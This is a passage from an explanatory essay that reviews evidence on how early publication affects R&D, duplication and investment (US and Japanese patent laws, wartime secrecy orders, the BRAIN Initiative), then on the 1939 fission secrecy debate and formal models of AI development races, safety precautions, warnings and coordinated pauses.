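where *a* and *b* are lists showing what share of each patent's codes falls into each of 7,154 categories. If half of one patent's codes concern batteries and half concern motors, while the other's are half batteries and half sensors, *S* is 0.5. Patents with identical codes score 1. They compared each patent with others in its field that different owners filed 19 to 36 months later, late enough for those owners to have read it.

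After the law, typical pairs of patents became more alike and the closest pairs became less alike. We would expect this if inventors borrowed ideas from further away and avoided repeating others' work. But the evidence on close pairs is thin. Their similarity fell by only 0.013, from an average of about 0.61, and a measure based on the patents' text instead of their codes shows no fall. Inventors also abandoned up to 5.2 percent fewer applications than the earlier trend implied, although this result comes from a before-and-after comparison without the European twins.

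The law made the most difference in fields where the patent office was slow. Before the law, applications on transmitting digital information waited about 48 months, and those on artificial flowers, wigs and masks only 19. Hegde and colleagues calculated how long a typical application from each company listed in the United States would have waited, given the company's fields, and compared the companies' research and development (R&D) spending between 1998 and 2003. Among companies with annual sales above 50 million dollars, a delay one standard deviation longer (about 1.4 years) was associated with 3.95 percent higher R&D spending after the law, which the published version rounds to 4 percent. The researchers compare this to the effect of raising the American R&D tax credit from 20 to at least 26 percent.

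This is better evidence on spending than any of the AI cases offer, but it is weaker than the twin comparison. The companies with the longest delays worked in fields such as digital communications, which the dot-com boom and crash hit hardest in the same years. The crash would more likely have cut their R&D than raised it, and the most and least affected companies had followed similar trends before the law. But companies have no European twins to compare them with. The 4 percent is also a difference between companies, so it doesn't measure how much the law changed total American R&D.

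It may seem odd that companies spent more when publication was saving them from wasted work. Hegde and colleagues explain it with a model in which an inventor decides whether to develop an idea that someone else may already have. Let *q* be the chance that nobody has it, *V* the value of the finished invention if so, and *c* the cost of development. In simplified form, with a duplicate worth nothing, the expected profit is

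- *qV* − *c* if the inventor learns about duplicates only after paying for development;
- *q*(*V* − *c*) if published applications reveal duplicates first.

The second is higher by (1 − *q*)*c*, the money that would have gone into duplicates. Inventors then spend less on ideas they would have pursued anyway, but some ideas that used to look too risky become worth trying. The table shows a hypothetical example in which each idea costs $10 million and has a 20 percent chance of being a duplicate.

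| | 100 strong ideas, worth $15 million each | 30 marginal ideas, worth $12 million each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit per idea, late publication | $2 million | −$0.4 million | |
| Expected profit per idea, early publication | $4 million | $1.6 million | |
| Spending, late publication | $1,000 million | $0 | $1,000 million |
| Spending, early publication | $800 million | $240 million | $1,040 million |
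| New inventions, late publication | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| New inventions, early publication | 80 | 24 | 104 |

Spending rises by 4 percent and the number of new inventions by 30 percent, so investment also becomes more productive. With 20 marginal ideas instead of 30, spending would fall to 960 million dollars, although there would still be more inventions than before. The model also allows for free-riding, in which inventors do less because they can rely on what others publish, so it doesn't predict whether spending rises or falls. The measured increase suggests that in this case the savings outweighed the free-riding.

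Hegde and colleagues cite two other studies of the same law with similar findings. Mohammadi and Khashabi found that it sped up corporate venture investment, and Hegde and Luo found that companies licensed patents earlier. Disclosure can earn the owner money through licensing, because a buyer who learns of the invention from the publication still needs the owner's permission to use it.

### Blocked applications and open libraries

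Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, tested duplication more directly by looking at applications that examiners blocked because an earlier patent already covered the idea. Each blocked application suggests that two inventors had paid for overlapping work. Using three methods, Lück and colleagues found that the American law reduced duplication in both the US and European patent systems. This is a different kind of evidence, and it supports the doubtful result on close pairs.

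Japan had made a similar change in 1971. Its patent office used to publish applications after examining them, on average 1,765 days after filing. The reform cut this to 549 days. Many inventors disliked earlier publication, and about 5,500 applications that would normally have been filed in early 1971 were filed in late 1970 instead. Kadowaki and Nagaoka therefore left out the months around the change and compared patents filed in the first nine months of 1970 with those filed in the last nine months of 1971.

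| Average per Japanese patent | Filed in 1970 | Filed in 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Later applications by others that cited it and failed | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Later applications by others that cited it and succeeded | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Later successful applications by the same owner that cited it | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Estimated value, in 2022 yen | 0.91 million | 1.22 million |

Early publication seems to have helped followers build on a patented invention and blocked others who had filed near-copies. Kadowaki and Nagaoka conclude that the second effect was larger, which made the average patent more valuable to its owner. This conclusion depends on their statistical adjustments, because in the raw averages the citations used to measure each effect both rose by about 0.2. They also estimate a patent's value from how long its owner kept it in force, and a patent from 1971 may have been worth more for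 reasons unrelated to publication.

After early publication began, blocked applications rose in Japan and fell in the United States. The results are compatible because the legal rules differ. A Japanese examiner could reject an obvious improvement on an earlier application only if that application was already public, so early publication gave examiners grounds for rejecting more. American examiners could also base such rejections on unpublished applications, so the fall in the United States is a better guide to whether inventors avoided duplicating each other.

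Kadowaki and Nagaoka also point to a benefit of publication that is missing from the usual arguments about copying. An inventor often doesn't know whether someone else filed first. Once the 18 months have passed with no earlier application published, the inventor can invest in production without fearing that a hidden rival owns the idea. Multiple discovery appears to be common. In a survey they cite, only 7.3 percent of Japanese inventors said they had no competitors for their invention, and a study of American patents found that 10 to 11 percent came from races in which others filed for the same invention at nearly the same time.

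The laws in America and Japan changed publication dates while leaving inventors' rights in place, but people may still learn little from reading patents. Lawyers write them to reveal as little as possible, and some companies tell engineers not to read them, because knowingly infringing a patent carries heavier penalties. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger used libraries to test whether access to patents matters, and summarised the results in a brief for the Cato Institute. Before the internet, people outside Washington could consult the full collection of American patents only at certain libraries. Between 1975 and 1997, the patent office added collections to 59 more existing libraries. A patent gave its owner the same rights everywhere in the country, so only access to the information differed from place to place.

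One study compared the areas around libraries' new patent collections with areas around nearby libraries that held other government documents. Local patenting rose by 17 percent, or about 2.5 patents a year per 100,000 residents. The published version gives a range of 8 to 20 percent. The effect disappeared beyond about 15 miles, the distance that people would travel to a library. It was strongest among young companies and in chemistry, where a formula is hard to disguise. There was no effect for collections that opened after patents went online. Libraries had to apply to join the program, so some may have applied because local inventors were becoming more active, but that would not easily explain why the effect ended at 15 miles or disappeared once patents were online.

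This is strong evidence that written methods help people who would otherwise lack them, since a large company in the 1980s could send someone to Washington to read patents. It also fits the case of DeepSeek-R1, whose method was most useful to universities and smaller companies.

### Inventions kept secret in wartime

During the Second World War, the American government restricted the publication of inventions, the opposite of what the 1999 law did. From July 1940, the patent office could order an inventor to keep an application secret if publication might harm national defence. It then stopped examining the application, so the inventor got no patent. Anyone who disclosed the invention risked two years in prison and a fine of 10,000 dollars. The inventor could offer the invention to the government and ask for payment later, but could not appeal the secrecy order.

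The office had issued 11,182 such orders by June 1945, for roughly one in 25 applications. They covered radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, among other fields. On 30 November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all of them at once, keeping fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear energy. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used the programme's sudden end to study the effects of secrecy, leaving out the nuclear patents.

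He first compared patent owners by what share of their wartime applications in a given field had become secret. The table gives his estimate of how much less likely an owner was to patent in that field after the war if all those applications had become secret, compared with an owner for whom almost none had. All the estimates adjust for how often each owner patented in the field in the early 1930s.

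| Period | All owners | Owners with fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | Owners with government research contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1950 | 27 points less likely | 67 points | No clear change |
| 1951–1955 | 30 points | 65 points | No clear change |
| 1956–1960 | 25 points | 40 points | No clear change |

The orders on nearly all these inventions lasted five years at most, but the owners were still avoiding the affected fields 15 years after the war. Gross suggests that changing the direction of research is expensive, so companies that had moved to other fields did not move back. Secrecy orders also continued on a smaller scale after the war, which may have kept some companies away. Patent counts can't show whether these companies stopped inventing or only stopped patenting. Gross thinks they invented less, because small companies reacted most and they find it harder than large ones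 to rely on trade secrets.

Gross next asked whether secrecy held back other inventors. The patent office had picked out important inventions to keep secret, and later patents cited them over 1.5 times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. A comparison of secret and public patents would therefore mislead, so he compared long secrecy with short secrecy. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months. Among owners without government research contracts, later patents were nearly 15 percent more likely to cite a secret patent from 1945 than one from 1940, after he allowed for the difference between ordinary patents from those years. The gap came mostly from patents that others filed three or four years after the original, and it faded for later ones. A generation of inventions that would have built on the secret ones seems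 to be missing, though the ideas were not lost for good.

Contractors' patents show no such loss, possibly because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with approved suppliers. Gross finds no clear effect when he pools contractors with everyone else, so the result holds for only part of the economy.

Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

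The policy appears to have kept inventions out of public view. Gross took 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents and tracked their use in other patents and in the millions of books that Google has scanned. Words from secret patents became more common only from 1945, when the secrecy orders were ending. In the earlier example, where a rival hears of a result through a leak in month *l*, the wartime orders pushed *l* back by years. But published words are a poor test of espionage, since a foreign government that stole a radar design would be unlikely to publish it. The government also restricted what people could say in other ways during the war, so patent secrecy can't explain the whole delay.

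Gross can't tell whether secrecy itself reduces investment, because the orders took away the patent and the right to sell as well as the right to publish. A company that can't earn anything from an invention has a reason to work on something else. He also doesn't find that research as a whole shrank. The fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war, and he has no good comparison to show how fast they would have grown without the orders.

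### Venture capital after the BRAIN Initiative

The patent studies provide little evidence about outside investors. *Venture Capital Response to Government-Funded Basic Science* (Rezaei and Yao, 2024) provides more, because it measures what venture capitalists did after the US government paid for basic neuroscience research and made much of it public. The research was part of the BRAIN Initiative, a programme to map the human brain that President Obama announced in 2013. American agencies spent over 5 billion dollars on it between 2014 and 2022, according to the paper's estimate. The programme required researchers to share their data.

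Rezaei and Yao studied American start-ups that received their first venture money between 2000 and 2019. They counted a start-up as neurotechnology if it had at least one patent related to neuroscience. They used difference-in-differences to compare the neurotechnology start-ups with four groups: all venture-backed start-ups, those with any patent, those in health care, and those that raised money within five years of the announcement.

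After the programme began, neurotechnology start-ups raised larger sums at higher valuations than each comparison group. They were also more likely to go public or to be sold for more than twice the money invested in them. The May 2025 version also reports that the programme raised the probability of getting venture funding at all. The estimates show no such advantage building up before 2013. Large drug companies had been cutting their neuroscience research in the preceding years.

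They explain the increase by saying that public research lowered technical uncertainty. Basic science often costs too much and takes too long for a venture fund, which must normally return its investors' money within 10 to 12 years. If a public project does the early work, a start-up can begin with a better idea of what is possible. The increase shows up in first funding rounds, when investors worry more about whether a technology will work than about whether it will sell. This resembles the example in which a demonstration raises a project's chance of success from 20 to 90 percent, except that the BRAIN Initiative also supplied methods and data.

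It also supplied people. Neurotechnology start-ups became 10 percent more likely to have an academic scientist or engineer in a senior job within three years of their founding. Those that hired a scientist who had published with the programme's money raised more than other neurotechnology start-ups. Google had similarly paid to hire the three people behind AlexNet, although it could read their paper for free. A simpler explanation for the link between hiring and fundraising is that promising start-ups find it easier both to hire good scientists and to raise money.

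The start-ups' patents also became twice as likely to use AI, relative to other start-ups' patents. AI was advancing quickly in these years, so investors might have favoured neurotechnology because it suited the new methods. Rezaei and Yao find similar results after excluding start-ups that use AI or very large datasets, so advances in AI are less likely to be the full explanation.

Their estimate that knowledge from the programme influenced 67 percent of all neuroscience patents is more doubtful. It comes from a language model they trained to distinguish patents that cite the programme's research from patents filed before the programme existed. The model could have learned to recognise any change in patents over those years, whether or not the programme caused it.

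The larger problem is that the study measures the effects of public money and open science together, so it doesn't show how much of the venture capitalists' response came from publishing the results and sharing the data. If the agencies had spent the same 5 billion dollars on research that stayed inside the funded laboratories, they would still have trained scientists whom start-ups could hire, and venture capitalists might have responded almost as strongly. The study is therefore weak evidence about the effect of publication, though it is decent evidence that public science can draw in private money instead of replacing it.

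### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference between patents and AI papers is that a patent still protects an invention after it is published. An inventor whose application was published early under the 1999 law lost some secrecy, but could stop others from copying the invention once the patent was granted and could claim royalties for use in the meantime. An AI laboratory that publishes a method in a paper usually gets no such protection, so publishing should reduce its return on research more than it reduced the inventor's. The 4 percent rise in R&D therefore probably overstates the effect of publishing on an AI laboratory's own research budget.

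Exclusive rights also change how rivals respond. A competitor who sees a patent application learns that someone else may already have a claim to the invention, and so has a reason to stop. When OpenAI showed that a reasoning model worked, nothing prevented DeepSeek from building one too. Publication can still save a competitor from rediscovering the same training method, but it gives much less reason to leave the field. Based on the finding on duplication, publication should improve the quality of AI investment without discouraging latecomers the way a patent does.

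The lags also differ. The American law brought publication forward by about 1.5 years, while delays in AI, such as DeepMind's reported embargo, are closer to six months. In the American data, each year of earlier publication was associated with about 2.8 percent more R&D, so six months would mean about 1.4 percent more if the effect is proportional. But six months is a long time in AI. MiniMax released a full-sized reasoning model five months after DeepSeek published its method. Hegde and colleagues also found the largest increases in R&D in fields where new patents quickly build on old ones, so a month of delay may matter more in AI than it did for the average patent.

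These are also averages over ordinary inventions, so they can hide what happens to a rare breakthrough. The American patents in the twin study received about 14.4 citations each in their first ten years. If one of the 316,563 had been as influential as the Transformer, and early publication had raised its citations from 50,000 to 100,000, the average would have gone up by 0.16, or about 1 percent. The studies could be right about typical inventions and still be almost no guide to the few AI results that people worry about publishing.

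Even if AI companies responded as the average listed company did, the effect would be too small to see in their budgets. Capital expenditure is not the same as R&D, but it gives a sense of scale. Four percent of the four largest American technology companies' capital expenditure in 2025 is about 16 billion dollars, equal to a little over five weeks of that year's growth in that spending.

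## Nuclear fission and formal models: what rivals do when they can see each other

Even if publication raised AI spending by a few percent, that would not show that anyone was racing, and a developer can race without spending an extra dollar. Take a laboratory that divides a budget of 100 million dollars between making its model more capable and making it safe:

| | Capability | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
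| At the start | $80 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| New customers bring in money | $110 million | $40 million | $150 million |
| Instead, it learns that a rival is close behind | $95 million | $5 million | $100 million |

The laboratory invests more when it has new customers and races when it has a close rival, but neither condition makes it do both. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which both can happen. In the model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter the market, but when there are only a few firms, giving them more resources can make development safer.

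AI companies don't publish how they divide their budgets, so it is hard to see which of these they are doing. The physicists who studied nuclear fission in 1939 left letters and telegrams that show what they knew about each other and when.

### Szilard's appeal

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split the nucleus of a uranium atom, a process now called fission. Physicists in Europe and America knew of the discovery by the end of January 1939, but they didn't yet know whether a splitting nucleus releases new neutrons. If it releases enough, each fission can cause more than one other, and the reaction grows by itself. After 80 rounds of doubling, one fission becomes about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

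Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, had worried about such chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that he had patented his early ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. When he now urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, warning that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and promising to cable if American physicists decided to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy, so Joliot had good reason to think that Columbia would publish first if he waited.

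Both groups found the new neutrons in March. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, then asked the journal to hold them. But Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had already sent a note to *Nature*, which printed it within days. Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, and a chain reaction depends on that number.

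Szilard and his friends then came close to an agreement. Under their plan, physicists would keep sending papers to journals to record who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. The editor of the *Physical Review* and a rival group in Washington joined the effort. So did two leading British physicists, who expected *Nature* to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but went along with the plan.

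The French refused. They cabled on 5 April that the proposal was reasonable but too late, since an American news service had already reported on the Washington group's neutrons. Those neutrons were a side effect and too few to sustain a chain reaction. Weart gives several other reasons for the refusal. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle, and his team expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons. They did not believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also feared that they would have trouble raising money for nuclear power if somebody else published first, so publishing was partly a way to attract investment to their own laboratory.

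On 22 April *Nature* published their second paper, which estimated about 3.5 neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either would have made a chain reaction look possible.

### What the April paper caused

Governments heard about uranium almost immediately. On 24 April the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the German army that recent nuclear physics might make possible an explosive far more powerful than any existing one. In London the physicist George Thomson read the French work and within weeks asked the British government for uranium. These events look like strong evidence that the April paper started a race, and Szilard's supporters have often presented them that way.

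The dates on which other scientists approached governments weaken the case. Georg Joos, a physicist in Göttingen, wrote to the German education ministry on 22 April, the day the paper came out, after hearing a colleague's talk on uranium. The talk must have drawn on earlier work, such as the March note or the discovery of fission. Fermi spoke to the US Navy on 17 March, before either French paper could have influenced him.

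Other physicists would also have found the number soon. Columbia had its own estimate of about two neutrons per fission by mid-March, and physicists in Leningrad measured it that spring. If the French had joined the pact, the number would have stayed out of print only until somebody outside the pact published it. That would probably have taken a few months, or perhaps a year if the Soviet physicists had also kept quiet. Harteck and Groth might not have needed the number, since they already knew from the March note that fission releases neutrons.

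Large spending did not follow the paper. Szilard thought money would be easy to find once he had seen the neutrons, and later admitted he was quite wrong. The American government's first grant for the work, in early 1940, was $6,000. Thomson could not get a chain reaction and nearly gave up. Most physicists who thought about a bomb still imagined one that needed tons of ordinary uranium, too heavy for any aircraft to carry.

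An unpublished calculation changed their minds. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government in a secret memorandum that a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would be enough for a bomb. The British passed their conclusions to the Americans in 1941, and the United States went on to spend about two billion dollars on the bomb. According to Weart, physicists in 1940 also kept secret that carbon could slow neutrons in a reactor and that a reactor could make plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb. So governments spent heavily only after the most useful results had become secret.

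The approach of war explains more than the April paper does. German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia the day before the Columbia group sent off its papers, and the German army took over uranium research when war began in September. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* describes how Szilard drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed that summer to warn President Roosevelt about German research. The April paper may have contributed indirectly to the letter by interesting German officials in uranium and so giving Szilard more to warn about. But he had feared a German bomb before the French published anything.

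Because of the paper, governments probably received their first letters about fission weeks or months earlier than they would have otherwise. There is little evidence that it changed when any country built a bomb. German officials reacted fastest, but Germany never built one.

### The silence and what Flerov made of it

Kowarski later described the months before the war as "collaboration by publication", in an interview in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*. His team and Fermi's worked in parallel and used each other's papers. This exchange ended for the French around September 1939, but American journals kept printing important results. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson on element 93, a step on the way to plutonium, and British physicists complained. By then Gregory Breit was organising a committee to which American journals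 would send sensitive papers before printing them. Unlike the officials who issued wartime patent secrecy orders, the committee had no legal power, but physicists complied. Glenn Seaborg's group wrote up the discovery of plutonium, but the details were not published until after the war, according to Inference (2021).

Secrecy may have misled the Germans about graphite. Fermi had found that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to work in a reactor, but Columbia did not publish the figure. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure, and his result turned the German project towards heavy water, which was scarce. This is the best case for withholding a method, since Bothe would have seen from a published figure that something was wrong. Graphite was not the only obstacle, though, because in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war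 and gave up control of the research.

Readers could also draw conclusions from the silence. In early 1942, Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh for responses to his own discovery about uranium. He found that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April.

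Flerov was right, but his letter probably didn't start the Soviet programme. In 1941, Soviet spies had obtained the British government's report on the bomb, which contained far more than anyone could infer from missing papers. Stalin approved a small project in the autumn of 1942. He gave it top priority for the country's resources only after Hiroshima, although spies had already described the plutonium bomb in some detail. Seeing that the bomb worked seems to have increased Soviet spending more than learning how to build it had.

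Stopping publication can therefore serve as a demonstration, because it suggests that a field has become valuable without revealing how to succeed in it. This happens only if readers notice a change, and Flerov would have seen no change at a laboratory that had never published on the subject.

### When everyone knows who is ahead

The physicists of 1939 argued about what a rival could learn. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies what rivals do once they know their relative positions, using a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

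Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It chooses only its level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

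Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.1 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could overtake it by choosing just under 0.4, which would give it an expected payoff of almost 0.4. Letting the leader win would give it only 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so it would overtake. The leader must lower its own safety until overtaking no longer pays. With a lead of Δ, that happens when

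*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* = Δ/*e*.

| Lead (Δ) | Leader's safety | Rival's payoff if it overtakes | Rival's payoff if it lets the leader win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The chance of disaster is 80 percent with a lead of 0.1 and 20 percent with a lead of 0.4. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

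If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. With two teams, each chooses a safety level *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, where *c* is its capability and *e* is the enmity between the teams. The more capable team wins, so a dangerous outcome requires both teams to be weak. When capabilities are public, a dangerous outcome requires only that the teams be close in capability. If the maximum capability is 4 and enmity is 0.5, there is a 14 percent chance that both teams are weak enough to take risks in the first case, and a 23 percent chance that they are close enough in the second.

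The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Danger is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Public information is usually more dangerous than private information, but it can be safer when enmity is low and capability differences matter little compared with risk-taking, as in the fourth row. The statement in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more teams know is therefore too strong, and the body of the paper qualifies it.

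In this model, a test score corresponds to public information because rivals can use it to see where they stand. A published method is different because it can raise a rival's capability. If it cuts the leader's lead from 0.4 to 0.1, the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.2. This quantifies Bostrom's worry that shared algorithms leave a leader no time for precautions, though the numbers come from assumptions, not measurements of laboratories.

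### Races that the stronger team can lose

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny advantage is worth a great deal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, think this is unrealistic, because research involves luck. They keep most of the model but give team *i* this chance of beating team *j*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*ᵢ − *k*ⱼ))),

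where *k* is a team's capability minus its safety and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. Decisiveness measures how reliably a small advantage turns into victory. If *m* is 0, both teams have an even chance whatever they do. As *m* grows without limit, the team that is ahead always wins, as in the older model.

For example, two equally capable teams with a safety level of 0.8 and an enmity of 0.9 each expect a payoff of 0.44. The table shows what one team gains by cutting its safety to 0.7 while the other stays at 0.8.

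| Decisiveness (*m*) | Its chance of winning after the cut | Its expected payoff after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 52% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.53 |

At a decisiveness of 1, cutting corners hardly improves a team's chances of winning and isn't worth the added risk of disaster. At 10, the gain clearly outweighs the risk, and the other team has the same reason to cut corners in response. So two teams that know they are level can still be careful if cutting corners does little to improve their chances.

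Public information has another benefit here, because a team that can see its true position won't take risks to catch up in the mistaken belief that it is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this benefit outweighs the danger of close rivals unless the race is highly decisive. With an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, for example, private information is riskier than public information until *m* reaches about 6, and less risky after that. As before, the teams are safest if they don't know even their own capability.

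They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing team may run dangerous tests too, so they model overall safety as a weighted average of both teams' levels. If the winner's safety of 0.9 counts for 70 percent and the loser's 0.4 for 30 percent, overall safety is 0.75. Each team then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it takes less care. This raises the risk whether capabilities are public or private, and the finding that public information is usually safer comes from lower decisiveness instead.

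Whether AI is a decisive race is debatable. In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that leading laboratories published their results while still investing in safety, which the older model does not predict. That is weak support, because the laboratories might have invested more in safety if they had known less about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when developers can predict what more effort will achieve. By that standard, the scaling laws made AI more decisive, since a laboratory could forecast how much its model would improve with extra computing power. But a laboratory that trains a slightly better model doesn't win anything permanent, and customers have switched between developers several times.

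The historical cases in Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted without proof about his country's long-range missiles. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of this. Fear of Germany similarly drove work on the atomic bomb, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for it had he known that the Germans would fail. But when the Soviet Union openly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States also sped up, and had its own satellite in orbit four months later.

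These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them knowing how they ended. The missile and space races also don't fit the assumption that each state's capability is fixed, which is made on the grounds that such races are too short for budgets to grow much. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and for several years it spent over 4 percent of its federal budget on NASA. Spending on the atomic bomb project also rose from almost nothing to 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944. In all three races, much of the response was extra spending, which the model leaves out.

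### Warnings that rivals don't believe

A laboratory might also disclose that its AI looks dangerous. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines why rivals might not slow down in response. In the model, two laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory may suspect that its rival is exaggerating the risk to slow it down.

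A calculation shows how much this suspicion can matter. Suppose that danger is real one time in five, and that a laboratory always warns when it is. If the laboratory also gives a false warning 5 percent of the time when there is no danger, 83 percent of its warnings are true. If it gives false warnings half the time when there is no danger, hoping to gain an advantage, only a third are true. A rival that will pause only if danger is more likely than not should then ignore all the laboratory's warnings, including the true ones.

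In the conference model, laboratories can fail to act together even on convincing evidence, because each fears losing its position and so sets the level of risk at which it would act too high. The problem gets worse if they share evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival could nearly verify it for itself. This complicates the decision about what to publish, because a rival advanced enough to check the warning is probably also close enough to overtake the laboratory that issued it, and close rivals are the dangerous ones in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

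*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that even a serious accident won't slow a race unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to make developers liable for damage. An accident might be more convincing than a warning, but it could speed the race up if each developer rates its own chances above its rival's. A developer will sometimes stop training after an incident, as OpenAI did in 2026, but its pauses lasted only weeks and its main competitors kept working.

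### Seeing a rival stop

Disclosure can also help rivals slow down together. At a conference in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if everyone else paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask what would make such a pause possible. In their model two firms advance at the same speed and choose when to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm, so a firm that stops alone loses business without removing the danger.

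If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, because each knows that its own decision will persuade its rival to stop too. If they find out slowly enough, both may continue until disaster. The outcome also depends on trust, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. Both firms keep going when trust is low and very probably stop when it is high.

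Between those levels, faster detection can make firms less likely to stop before it makes them more likely to. A firm that was willing to stop without waiting for its rival may prefer to wait once it can quickly confirm whether the rival has stopped. If both firms wait, neither stops. Being the first to stop becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore disagree with any simple rule that transparency is good or bad.

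A longer delay also lets a firm gain more by cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers firms that agree to work at a fraction *g* of full speed. If one firm secretly returns to full speed and its rival notices after *L* months, the first firm gains a lasting lead of *L*(1 − *g*) months of work. For example, if they agreed on half speed and the rival takes four months to notice, the lead is two months. An outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay. But if the risk of disaster is too small compared with the profit from going faster, the firms won't keep to any pace below full speed, however short the delay.

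This suggests a kind of disclosure that neither Szilard's pact nor the arguments about papers cover. A company can let others verify how fast it is working without revealing how its models work or what they scored. What a government believes about its rivals may still matter more. Axios reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. A Chinese pause that American inspectors could confirm might change his mind, though a Chinese test score would be unlikely to.

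Seeing a rival move ahead doesn't always make a firm hurry, either. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may delay releasing a product to learn from its rival's experience. Google fell somewhat behind by keeping its chatbot private until ChatGPT came out, but it also learned what customers wanted and which mistakes they would forgive while OpenAI took the risks.

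### Care, spending and a possible test

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each team starts the race with a randomly assigned capability, so the models can predict how much care a team will take but not how much it will spend. A published score could make a laboratory cut its safety testing in half, double its budget, or do both, but the models cover only the cut in testing. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a version in which states choose how much to spend and may do best by staying out. Most countries never tried to build nuclear weapons, although everyone knew after 1945 that it could be done.

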